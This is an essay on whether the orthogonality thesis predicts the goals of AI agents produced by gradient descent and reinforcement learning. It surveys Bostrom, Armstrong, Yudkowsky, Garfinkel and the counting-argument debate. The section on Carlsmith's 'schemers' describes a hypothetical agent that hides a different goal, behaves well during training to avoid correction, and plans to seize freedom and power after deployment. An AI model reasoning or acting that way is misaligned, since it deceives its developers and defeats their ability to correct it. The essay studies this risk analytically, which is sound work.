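# Whether the orthogonality thesis applies to agents likely to emerge from training

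## What the orthogonality thesis claims and how training makes an agent

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that high intelligence does not commit an agent to any particular goal. If it is true, a very capable machine could aim at human welfare, at calculating the digits of pi, or at something no human has ever wanted. Writers on the dangers of AI use the thesis as a premise because it implies that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be good.

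The standard statement of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, each point represents a combination of the two. Bostrom claims that an agent could have nearly any of these combinations.

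Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in this sense.

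An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom explains the term "final goal" only as "purposes". In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, Stuart Armstrong adds an informal test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

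The stock example of an intelligent agent with a strange final goal is the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into factories for them. The encyclopedia entry LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the goal exact. The agent values each paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts, and it takes whichever action it expects to yield the highest total:

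$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i T_i \;\Big|\; a\Big]$$

where $T_i$ is the number of seconds for which paperclip $i$ exists. The choice of object is deliberately silly. As GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* explains, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips stir no feelings of the kind that curing cancer or winning wars would.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very weak mind may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself might not remain intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid. These limits don't rule out the paperclip maximizer, because its goal can be stated in a sentence and intelligence helps it make paperclips. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a pairing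 of intelligence and goal can be logically possible and still hard to build. The thesis does not imply that people who knew how to make a superintelligence could easily give it a goal of their choosing.

### The view that the thesis opposes

In the opening note to an early draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong said he was arguing against the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine." In the published version, he cites scholars who have developed this thought in more detail. A. Kornai starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and M. R. Waser holds that certain moralities are attractors towards which any AI would drift, given mild starting constraints.

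Bostrom tries to answer this view without settling what morality is. David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. But Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs recommended. Or it might plan impeccably but lack whatever faculty a fully rational being uses to grasp moral facts.

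These replies remove an obstacle, but they do not show that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. There are two main arguments that it could, one from Armstrong and one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong concedes that the thesis, taken literally, is false. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become intelligent, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unworkably complex, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

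Armstrong first considers agents in theory. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, is a mathematical ideal of an agent. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, revises the weights as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The definition doesn't specify what is rewarded, so AIXI could pursue a high paperclip count or a high score on a measure of human health. No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable relatives need absurd amounts of computing power. To extend the argument to real agents, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with the paperclip goal designing the best paperclip-making agent that could run on hardware in our universe. The result would be an efficient real-world agent with that goal. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the argument only requires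 that the design exists.

Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that for some goal, no such design exists. Then no pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue that goal, no evolutionary pressure could produce one, and a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

The second step concerns agents that people could build, assuming they can build human-level AI at all. In one classical design, the program contains a separate utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, so a programmer can change the agent's goal by replacing the formula and leaving the rest alone. Armstrong does not rely on this case, because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not work that way. He starts instead from the range of goals that people have had, from those of religious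 saints to those of serial killers, and reasons that an AI could share any of them, if only as a digital copy of the person's brain. To extend that range, one could copy the brain of a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and alter the copy to value paperclips instead. Or one could build a system from two parts, a capable worker that values its own survival above everything and a simple monitor that erases the worker if paperclip production falls. People with a gun to their heads pursue all sorts of ends without becoming any less able, and the combined system would likewise put its full ability into making paperclips. Armstrong concludes that human builders could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend. He presents these considerations as making the thesis more likely for buildable agents, not as proving it.

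Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at his third step, superintelligent machines. A process such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement would have to produce them, and it might reach only some goals. He separates two versions of this worry. "Convergence" is the claim that every human-designed superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. He argues that a builder who wanted paperclips would try hard to prevent convergence, since a successor with some other goal would make fewer of them. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. If a human-level agent with the paperclip goal could ask the oracle which plan yields the most paperclips, the pair would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So anyone who denies that such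 a maximizer could exist must also deny that an oracle could be built. Armstrong admits that the argument has less force against incompleteness.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the design space

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues from the number of possible minds. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, the claim that none pursues paperclips has $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it. There are equally many chances for at least one of them to pursue paperclips. Humans share one brain architecture and occupy a tiny part of this space, so what a person finds unthinkable is poor evidence about the rest of it.

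This is a very general argument for existence, and Yudkowsky knows that it proves little by itself. The same reasoning suggests that some mind somewhere believes that 2 + 2 = 5. In his Arbital entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, he grants that a doubter could accept that such minds are possible and still expect them to be weak, defective or unlikely ever to occur.

His second argument is that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than pursuing it for payment. In Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, another version of the same entry, he supposes that aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humanity makes. People would have no special trouble knowing what to do. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield, search for plans with a high yield, and remember to eat and do whatever else kept production going. These plans depend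 on factual questions, whose answers are the same no matter who asks or why. An agent that picks the actions with the highest expected yield, without any payment, has exactly the same problem to solve.

Yudkowsky draws a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that the design space contains an agent with the paperclip goal, because the goal is tractable. The strong one is that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, since pursuing paperclips is no harder for it than making them for pay would be for an equally intelligent human. The strong conclusion would fail if a paperclip maximizer had to stay a little stupid to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. Yudkowsky answers that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he expects murders to follow, and a paperclip maximizer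 would likewise refuse to be made benevolent because it expects fewer paperclips. The argument excludes goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

These claims concern the design space as a whole. Yudkowsky says explicitly that a particular architecture may suit some goals and not others. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can only pursue goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating large diamonds in the world. Which goals a given method of construction tends to produce is a separate question that depends on how the method works.

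### How engineers make a present-day agent

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which process numbers in many stages. Each stage multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next stage. A large language model has billions of weights, which together with the network's layout determine how it responds to any input. Engineers choose the layout but not the weights, which start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

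Training is an automatic search for better weights. Engineers first define a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. The computer then works out, for every weight at once, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the downhill direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

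Here $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The computer repeats this step many times on fresh data, and nobody needs to know what any individual weight does.

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in enormous amounts of text. The loss for a single prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 50 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. To reduce the loss across trillions of tokens, the model has to learn grammar, then facts, and eventually something that works like reasoning, because a model that can follow a calculation is better at predicting its last line. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been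 trained to act as an assistant.

Post-training is the second stage. Engineers usually begin with examples of good answers, on which the model trains with the same loss as before. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a course of action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \,(R - b)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

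where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ in situation $x$, $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. If $y$ did better than the baseline, its probability rises; if worse, it falls. The reward may come from human raters, from a second network that engineers have trained to predict the raters' choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Given tools and long tasks to practise on, a text predictor becomes an agent in this way, able to plan and act over many steps.

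Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to manage a simulated paperclip factory, with the number of paperclips per shift as the reward. At first the agent's commands are useless. After very many shifts, it orders wire in time, schedules repairs and fills the warehouse. The engineers wrote the network's layout, the simulator and the line of code that counts the paperclips, but nobody wrote a final goal into the agent. The counting line is part of the training program, where it determined how the agent's weights changed. The company can delete it before putting the agent to work without changing what the agent does. If the agent has a final goal, it is somewhere in the weights, which are a large table of numbers, and the engineers cannot simply look it up.

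Developers of language models write descriptions of the character they want a model to have, and use them in training and as instructions. But the model receives these descriptions as text, like everything else it reads. Whether it comes to pursue the aims they describe for their own sake depends on how training has changed its weights.

Early writers imagined a different kind of machine. In 2003 Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence's original motivations were up to its designers, and in his paperclip maximizer example, well-meaning programmers made a mistake in its goal system. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky later said he had meant the example to be about an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. That version is much closer to the factory agent, and in it paperclips stand for whatever goal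 training happens to produce.

An existence argument does not establish how often training would produce an agent like the paperclip maximizer. In applying the thesis to trained systems, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. That claim is compatible with almost any probability that the system will have a given goal. Armstrong himself expected that the methods people actually use would focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. The remaining question is which agents gradient descent, or a process like evolution, would produce with more than negligible probability, and whether any of them would resemble the paperclip maximizer.

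## Possible, likely and independent: three readings of the thesis

Writers use the orthogonality thesis to mean three different things. Some mean that a highly intelligent agent with a harmful goal can exist, some that people are likely to build one, and some that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Different evidence would support each claim.

The possibility reading is an existence claim. Let $c$ be a level of capability and $g$ a final goal. For more or less every pair of the two, there is at least one possible agent $a$ that has both:

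$$\exists\, a:\; C(a) = c \;\text{ and }\; G(a) = g$$

The formula contains no probability and mentions no method of building the agent.

The likelihood reading concerns a particular way of making agents. Let $T$ be a training process, $U$ the set of goals that people would not want a powerful agent to have, and $c^*$ the level of capability at which an agent could do serious harm. On this reading, the probability

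$$P(g \in U \mid T,\; c \ge c^*)$$

is substantial. Nobody can assess this claim without knowing which process $T$ is. It could be true of one company's methods and false of another's.

On the independence reading, learning how capable an agent is barely changes what one should expect its goal to be:

$$P(g \mid T, c) \approx P(g \mid T) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and } c$$

Independence does not imply danger, because a process that gave 99 per cent of its agents the same benevolent goal at every level of capability would satisfy the formula.

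Suppose that four training processes produce agents with harmful goals at these imaginary rates:

| Training process | Harmful goals among modestly capable agents | Harmful goals among highly capable agents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 1% |
| D | 1% | 60% |

The possibility reading is consistent with every row. It requires only that highly capable agents with harmful goals can exist, and it would still hold if none of these processes ever produced one. Accepting this reading alone gives no reason to expect process A's 1 per cent rather than process B's 60 per cent. For harmful goals, the independence reading is true of A and B and false of C and D. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings wisdom would expect process C.

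Whether 1 per cent counts as "substantial" depends on the stakes and the number of attempts. If developers ran process A a hundred times, and the outcomes were independent of one another, the chance of at least one harmful agent would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Copies of one trained model would not count as separate attempts, because they share weights.

If no highly capable agent could have a harmful goal, every figure in the right-hand column would have to be zero. On the possibility reading, the thesis implies that they don't have to be zero, but it doesn't determine what they are.

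### Where the thesis enters the argument for AI risk

The philosophers Müller and Cannon describe the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The other is the "singularity claim", roughly that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which people lose control of it. That claim alone does not imply a catastrophe, since the superintelligence might be benevolent, so proponents of the argument add the orthogonality thesis.

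On the possibility reading, the two premises show that a catastrophe could happen. To conclude that one is reasonably probable, the argument also needs the likelihood reading, applied to whatever process will build the machine, and some reason to think that an agent with an unwanted goal would do serious damage. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with widely different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Bostrom presents the two theses together and concludes only that they point to "some potential dangers".

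Müller and Cannon suggest that the standard argument is also flawed because the singularity claim concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence. Haggstrom (2021) defends the argument against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. But the conclusion he defends is about a "carelessly handled" breakthrough, and how careful the builders will be is a fact about the process that does not follow from the thesis.

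Yudkowsky's Arbital entry makes a similarly limited claim. He uses the thesis as a premise for two practical conclusions, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail when trying to. The thesis therefore also counts against the pessimistic view that any AI would end up caring only about its own survival.

### Whether people confuse the readings

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 by a writer called Sasha, criticizes people who worry about AI for shifting between the readings. It compares this to a motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders live in an exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreat to a strong tower (the motte) when attacked. The possibility reading is the motte. The likelihood reading is an inner bailey, which Sasha finds plausible but in need of its own evidence, and the independence reading is an outer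 bailey.

Sasha had several conversations in which people answered doubts about the level of risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes, as if illustrating the conclusion were the same as arguing for it. Sasha thinks some people go further. They reason that since goals are independent of intelligence, and very few of the enormous number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile. As the example of a uniformly benevolent process shows, that inference also requires the assumption that building an AI is like drawing a goal at random from the whole space.

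To find out how common the confusion was, Sasha ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. Someone then pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication", which would make their answer correct. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. But early in that poll a commenter had called the claim of no statistical relationship clearly false, which probably put people off choosing it. Sasha admits that the samples were very small and guesses that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading. The two polls point in opposite directions, so they don't support a much narrower estimate.

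The essay's published examples are better evidence. One academic paper on catastrophic risk describes the goals of an artificial intelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos on AI safety, asked in a comment why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. Sasha also cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who describes a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. This case is less clear, because MacAskill does not attribute that near-certainty to the thesis, and Sasha could not remember whether Bostrom had.

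In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that the "tower" simply is the thesis. He agreed that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but thought Sasha had overstated its popularity among experts, who also appeal to instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying what people want. He objected that neither poll mentioned that the programmers would be trying to make the AI safe. Byrnes accepts something like the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated across all possible intelligent programs. He gives much less credence to the claim that an AI made by human programmers would have a random goal, even though he is pessimistic about the outcome.

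Sasha replied that the essay was about non-experts, who make up most of the movement and help to decide where its money goes. Two readers said they had been somewhat confused themselves. One had taken the thesis to be the main reason for researchers' concern. The other, who had spoken to Sasha beforehand, had never thought about the difference between there being no known law that links intelligence to motivation and there being almost no correlation between them.

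The phrase "by default" caused similar trouble in the comments. One reader took "not aligned by default" to mean that a random AI would probably have the wrong goals. Another used it to mean that AI would turn out badly if developers carried on as usual and made no concerted effort to address the danger. These are probabilities under two different processes, and developers don't use the first, which is picking an AI at random.

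### What Bostrom and Armstrong wrote

The word "orthogonal" suggests the independence reading because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". In geometry it only means "at right angles", and two variables plotted on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. On a chart of people's heights and weights, for example, taller people tend to weigh more.

Bostrom's formal statement plainly fits the possibility reading, since it is about "possible agents" and what could "in principle" go together. Elsewhere in the paper he writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". This is a mistake if read as a claim about probability, because the thesis does not imply statistical independence. But he is arguing in that sentence that an agent's behaviour may be predictable despite the independence he describes.

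He also says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Sasha reads this as claiming a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and motivation. A better reading is that some goals are easier for builders to install than others, at any level of intelligence. If true, this would make unwanted goals more likely, but it needs support from facts about how people build AI, and the thesis contains none.

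The abstract of Armstrong's paper describes Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", and says the paper will defend a narrower version. In the body, Armstrong says he won't try to show that the two vary freely in any dynamical sense, only that agents with the various combinations can exist. For agents that people could build, he defends a still weaker claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Sasha thinks this naturally suggests that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any goal. Byrnes objects that the word "constraint" doesn't mean that, and he is right. The rules of chess, for example, put little constraint on White's first move, allowing twenty options, but most games open with one of a handful.

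Some other passages in Armstrong's paper fit the charge better. He opens with a list of scientists ranging from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton) and the murderous (Ted Kaczynski), and takes it as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect a person's ethics. The list is weak evidence of independence among humans, since he picked the names for their variety and did not compare them with less intelligent people. He ends by saying that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an agent's goals, and that we cannot rely on an agent to be moral just because it is superintelligent. Sasha points out that people rely on many regularities that are less than certain. If intelligence were strongly correlated with good goals, knowing that an agent was intelligent would be a useful shortcut, even if exceptions were possible. That correlation could be strong even if Armstrong is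 right that human-built superintelligences would not all share a small set of goals.

His advice to AI designers is more careful. He says the thesis's relevance for them is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they will have to work at instilling the goals they want. Both papers therefore argue for the possibility reading, though occasional phrases claim more. The confusion has lasted. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, still has to separate "logical possibility" from "empirical reality" before arguing about which goals competition would favour.

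### Bostrom's three ways to predict an AI's goals

Bostrom gives three grounds on which someone could predict what a superintelligence would want or do.

Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent agent will pursue. The first is the competence of its designers. If they can engineer the agent to stably pursue the goal they set, then anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict what it will pursue. The second is inheritance. A digital copy of a human brain might keep the person's motivations even after later enhancement made it superintelligent, though Bostrom warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them. The third is instrumental convergence, which lets an observer predict some of an agent's intermediate aims without knowing its final goal. These predictions become more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more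 intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its ends.

In the notation above, competent design and brain copying are both processes $T$ for which $P(g \mid T)$ is concentrated on a few goals. This is compatible even with the independence reading, because we could learn a great deal about an agent's goal from how people made it even if we could learn nothing about that goal from its intelligence.

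None of this lets us predict the final goal of an agent like the one trained to run a paperclip factory. Its engineers wrote no goal into it, and it is not a copy of a person. We might infer from instrumental convergence that it would want a reliable supply of wire, but to predict its final goal, we would have to know which goals the training process tends to produce.

### Steering wheels and loaded dice

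Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused his criticism on the process in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He accepts that an AI could in principle pursue a bizarre goal very effectively. But he rejects an inference he finds in early writing on AI risk, that if most of the possible ways to make a technology have some property, the technology will probably have it. Most possible ways to build a car leave out a working steering wheel that the driver can reach, yet cars have steering wheels. If an aeroplane has twenty windows that can each be open or shut, only one of the $2^{20}$ (just over a million) possible arrangements has every window shut, but it would be foolish to predict that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open.

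Garfinkel accepts that the proportion of designs with a property may have some predictive value, but says it can matter less than whether the development process favours benign designs. He expects AI developers to favour them. He thinks progress will probably be gradual, so people will notice deceptive or unreliable systems while those systems are still weak, and will steer away from them. He also thinks developers give a system its goals and abilities together, so they are unlikely to end up with a very capable agent that has a wildly wrong goal.

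The example refutes the inference as a general rule, but it is less reassuring about AI. Developers can select only against defects they can observe. Anyone who sits in a car will notice that the steering wheel is missing, whereas engineers cannot simply look up a trained agent's goal. Garfinkel concedes something close to this when he describes a city-planning AI that appears to want roughly what a human planner would want, but whose aims are slightly off in a way that nobody can detect.

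Defenders of the early arguments also appeal to the burden of proof. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing, nobody knew how people would build advanced AI, and many assumed that its intelligence would make it good. The defenders say that for someone in that position, facts about the whole space of goals ought to count for a lot. Imagine that a stranger is about to roll a many-sided die that is covered in unfamiliar symbols and labelled as loaded. At first you believe that something bad will happen if one particular symbol comes up. Then you learn that it will happen unless one particular symbol comes up. You should become much more worried, even though you know that the symbols are not equally likely.

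A second analogy concerns the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. It would be reasonable to be very confident that its map looks different from Earth's, because maps like Earth's are a tiny fraction of the possible maps. This is true even though coastlines are not drawn at random and the Earth-sized planet we know best is Earth itself. By the same reasoning, anyone who claims that an AI's goals will be fine by default bears the burden of proof.

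Critics answer that people were never so ignorant about AI, because they knew it would be a technology, and people generally build technologies that do what they want. Defenders object that this comparison is only one of several. They say AI might equally resemble an invasive species, or the many inventions that worked as intended but also had harmful side effects.

The die analogy depends on a symmetry. Someone who has no idea which way a die is loaded has no reason to favour any symbol, so each gets the same probability, just as if the die were fair. AI developers, however, are trying to load the die towards the symbol they want, and the main uncertainty is how well they will succeed. Let $q$ be the probability that training produces an acceptable goal because the developers hit their target, and let $s$ be the share of acceptable goals among the results when they miss. Then

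$$P(\text{harmful goal}) = (1 - q)(1 - s)$$

If $s$ is close to zero, the rate of harmful goals is close to $1 - q$. That is about 1 per cent when $q$ is 0.99, as in process A, and about 60 per cent when $q$ is 0.4, as in process B. The size of the space of goals does not affect $q$. It might not determine $s$ either, because misses may cluster around the target. Garfinkel thinks they would. He argues that small changes to a neural network's weights usually produce small changes in behaviour, so a system that kills people for their atoms would have missed by a long way.

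The critics also question whether nearly all goals are dangerous. Bostrom's formal statement of instrumental convergence covers "a wide range" of final goals, which may be far short of a vast majority, although in the preceding paragraph he writes "almost any final goal", which supports the stronger claim. That claim seems not to account for bounded goals, which an agent can achieve with limited means before stopping, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and doing nothing else.

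The defenders respond that people have tried hard to describe safe goals of this sort for a superintelligence, and that every attempt has failed once someone worked out the details. The critics reply that those failures show only that nobody can write "put the strawberry on the plate" as a simple formula for a superintelligence to maximize safely. Humans are generally intelligent, they note, and have such goals. Nobody knows how to put a simple formula into a trained agent either, so the critics see no reason to treat unlimited goals as the normal case, and they say that doing so assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

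The defenders then ask the critic to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot, on a planet of slow-witted aliens who have trained it to be smarter and faster than they are. The aliens order the critic to put a berry on a plate. The critic could easily overpower them and go home to rescue everyone on Earth, and would surely not bother with the berry. On this view, people stick to small tasks because they already share the aims of those around them or lack the power to do anything else. But the critic in the story leaves because of large ambitions that existed before the order, and the dispute is about whether a trained agent would have such ambitions.

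The burden-of-proof argument works against someone who presumes that an AI's goals will be good without explaining how it will acquire them. It does not justify a high estimate of danger once there is a known process to examine. The case for bounded goals is limited in the same way. A person who puts a strawberry on a plate and sits down again shows only that a capable agent can have a bounded goal. That possibility is no better evidence of what gradient descent will produce than the possibility of a paperclip maximizer.

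## Whether counting possible goals tells us which are likely

Cars have steering wheels because engineers discard designs without them, and training similarly selects against agents that perform badly. A more careful counting argument allows for this selection by counting only the agents that would do well in training. If most of those agents have goals that nobody wanted, selecting for good performance would not remove them, since they all perform well.

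*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out this argument in detail and applies it to an especially dangerous sort of agent, the schemer. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose the agent in the paperclip factory comes to want the universe to contain as many staples as possible. It knows that it is in training, and that if it makes few paperclips, training will change its weights, perhaps including the ones that make it want staples. It also expects much more freedom once the company puts it to work. So for now it makes as many paperclips as it can, and its record looks just like that of an agent that cares about paperclips.

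For this to happen, the agent has to understand its situation, care about what happens after the "episode" ends, and conclude that earning reward now will help it later. The episode is the period over which training rewards the agent for results, which in the factory is one shift. Carlsmith is unsure that the agent's conclusion would often be sound, because training might keep changing its goal however well it behaved. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him stack better, which might leave him obsessed with bricks.

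### The strict and hazy arguments

What Carlsmith calls the "strict" counting argument has four steps:

1. Agents that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can score highly with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So there are more possible high-scoring schemers than possible high-scoring agents of other kinds.
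4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

In the factory, an agent could score highly because it wanted exactly what the engineers rewarded, paperclips made during the shift. It could also want something that always accompanied this in training, such as a full warehouse at closing time, or the reward itself, a high reading on the paperclip counter. Each of these goals has to match what training rewards quite closely, but a schemer's goal doesn't have to match it at all. Whether an agent wants staples, happiness or copper wire over all of future time, it has the same reason to make paperclips this shift.

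Steps 1 to 3 compare numbers of possible agents, but step 4 is about probability, and Carlsmith does not endorse the move from one to the other. It would be valid if training were equally likely to produce each of the high-scoring agents, but schemers differ from other agents in ways that might affect what gradient descent finds. He compares the problem to guessing where a man went for dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio doesn't justify odds of ten to one, because the man may prefer Mexican food. It still has some relevance, because a larger number of restaurants probably includes a wider range of quality.

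Selection during training can also outweigh enormous differences in the number of possible goals of each kind. Carlsmith supposes, as an example, that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The ratio shrinks only if the steps select against schemers. Carlsmith thinks they might, because a schemer has to work out when to behave and watch for chances to escape, and that effort could lower its score.

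Carlsmith does endorse the "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so unless we have further reason to think training won't produce one, we should give the possibility substantial weight. The number of goals matters here, but it doesn't determine a specific probability. A model could in principle do well in training because it wanted the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would give that story less weight because it depends on one peculiar goal.

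He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his gut estimate that the probability of scheming is about 25 per cent. That estimate is for a model that coherently pursues goals, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and has gone through standard training on long and varied real-world tasks.

### A parody about arithmetic

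Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether neural networks overfit, a question whose answer we already know. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but not the pattern behind them, so it fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, but it can get them wrong in a vast number of ways. If the strict counting argument were sound, a network that fits its training data would almost certainly overfit.

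They work out the numbers for an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions that assign one of these sums to each pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training set contained 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to each of those leaves

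$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions with a perfect training score. Almost all of them are useless for addition. A function picked at random from this set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on each unseen problem, so on average it would solve about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. The share of functions that solve more than half was too small for the software that Belrose and Pope tried. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet the trained networks do generalize to problems outside the training set.

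The count also predicts that wider networks will do worse on new examples, because they can represent more functions. In practice they usually do better, and with suitably scaled training settings they never do worse. Networks do well on new examples even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by training networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

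The parody also has a hazy version, in which a network seems to have many ways to overfit and still score highly, so without a further reason to expect otherwise, we should give overfitting substantial weight. Belrose and Pope point out that many machine learning researchers once found this reasoning appealing, and that deep learning proved them wrong.

The parody shows that the strict argument fails as a general form of inference. If a ratio as lopsided as the one for addition doesn't predict what training produces, then a large ratio of schemers to other agents doesn't by itself show that training is likely to produce schemers. The hazy argument is harder to refute because its conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial weight in the absence of other information.

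### Indifference, and what to be indifferent about

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it predicts every angle equally often, including those where the die balances on a corner. And if we count two outcomes for any event, that it happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives every event a probability of one half.

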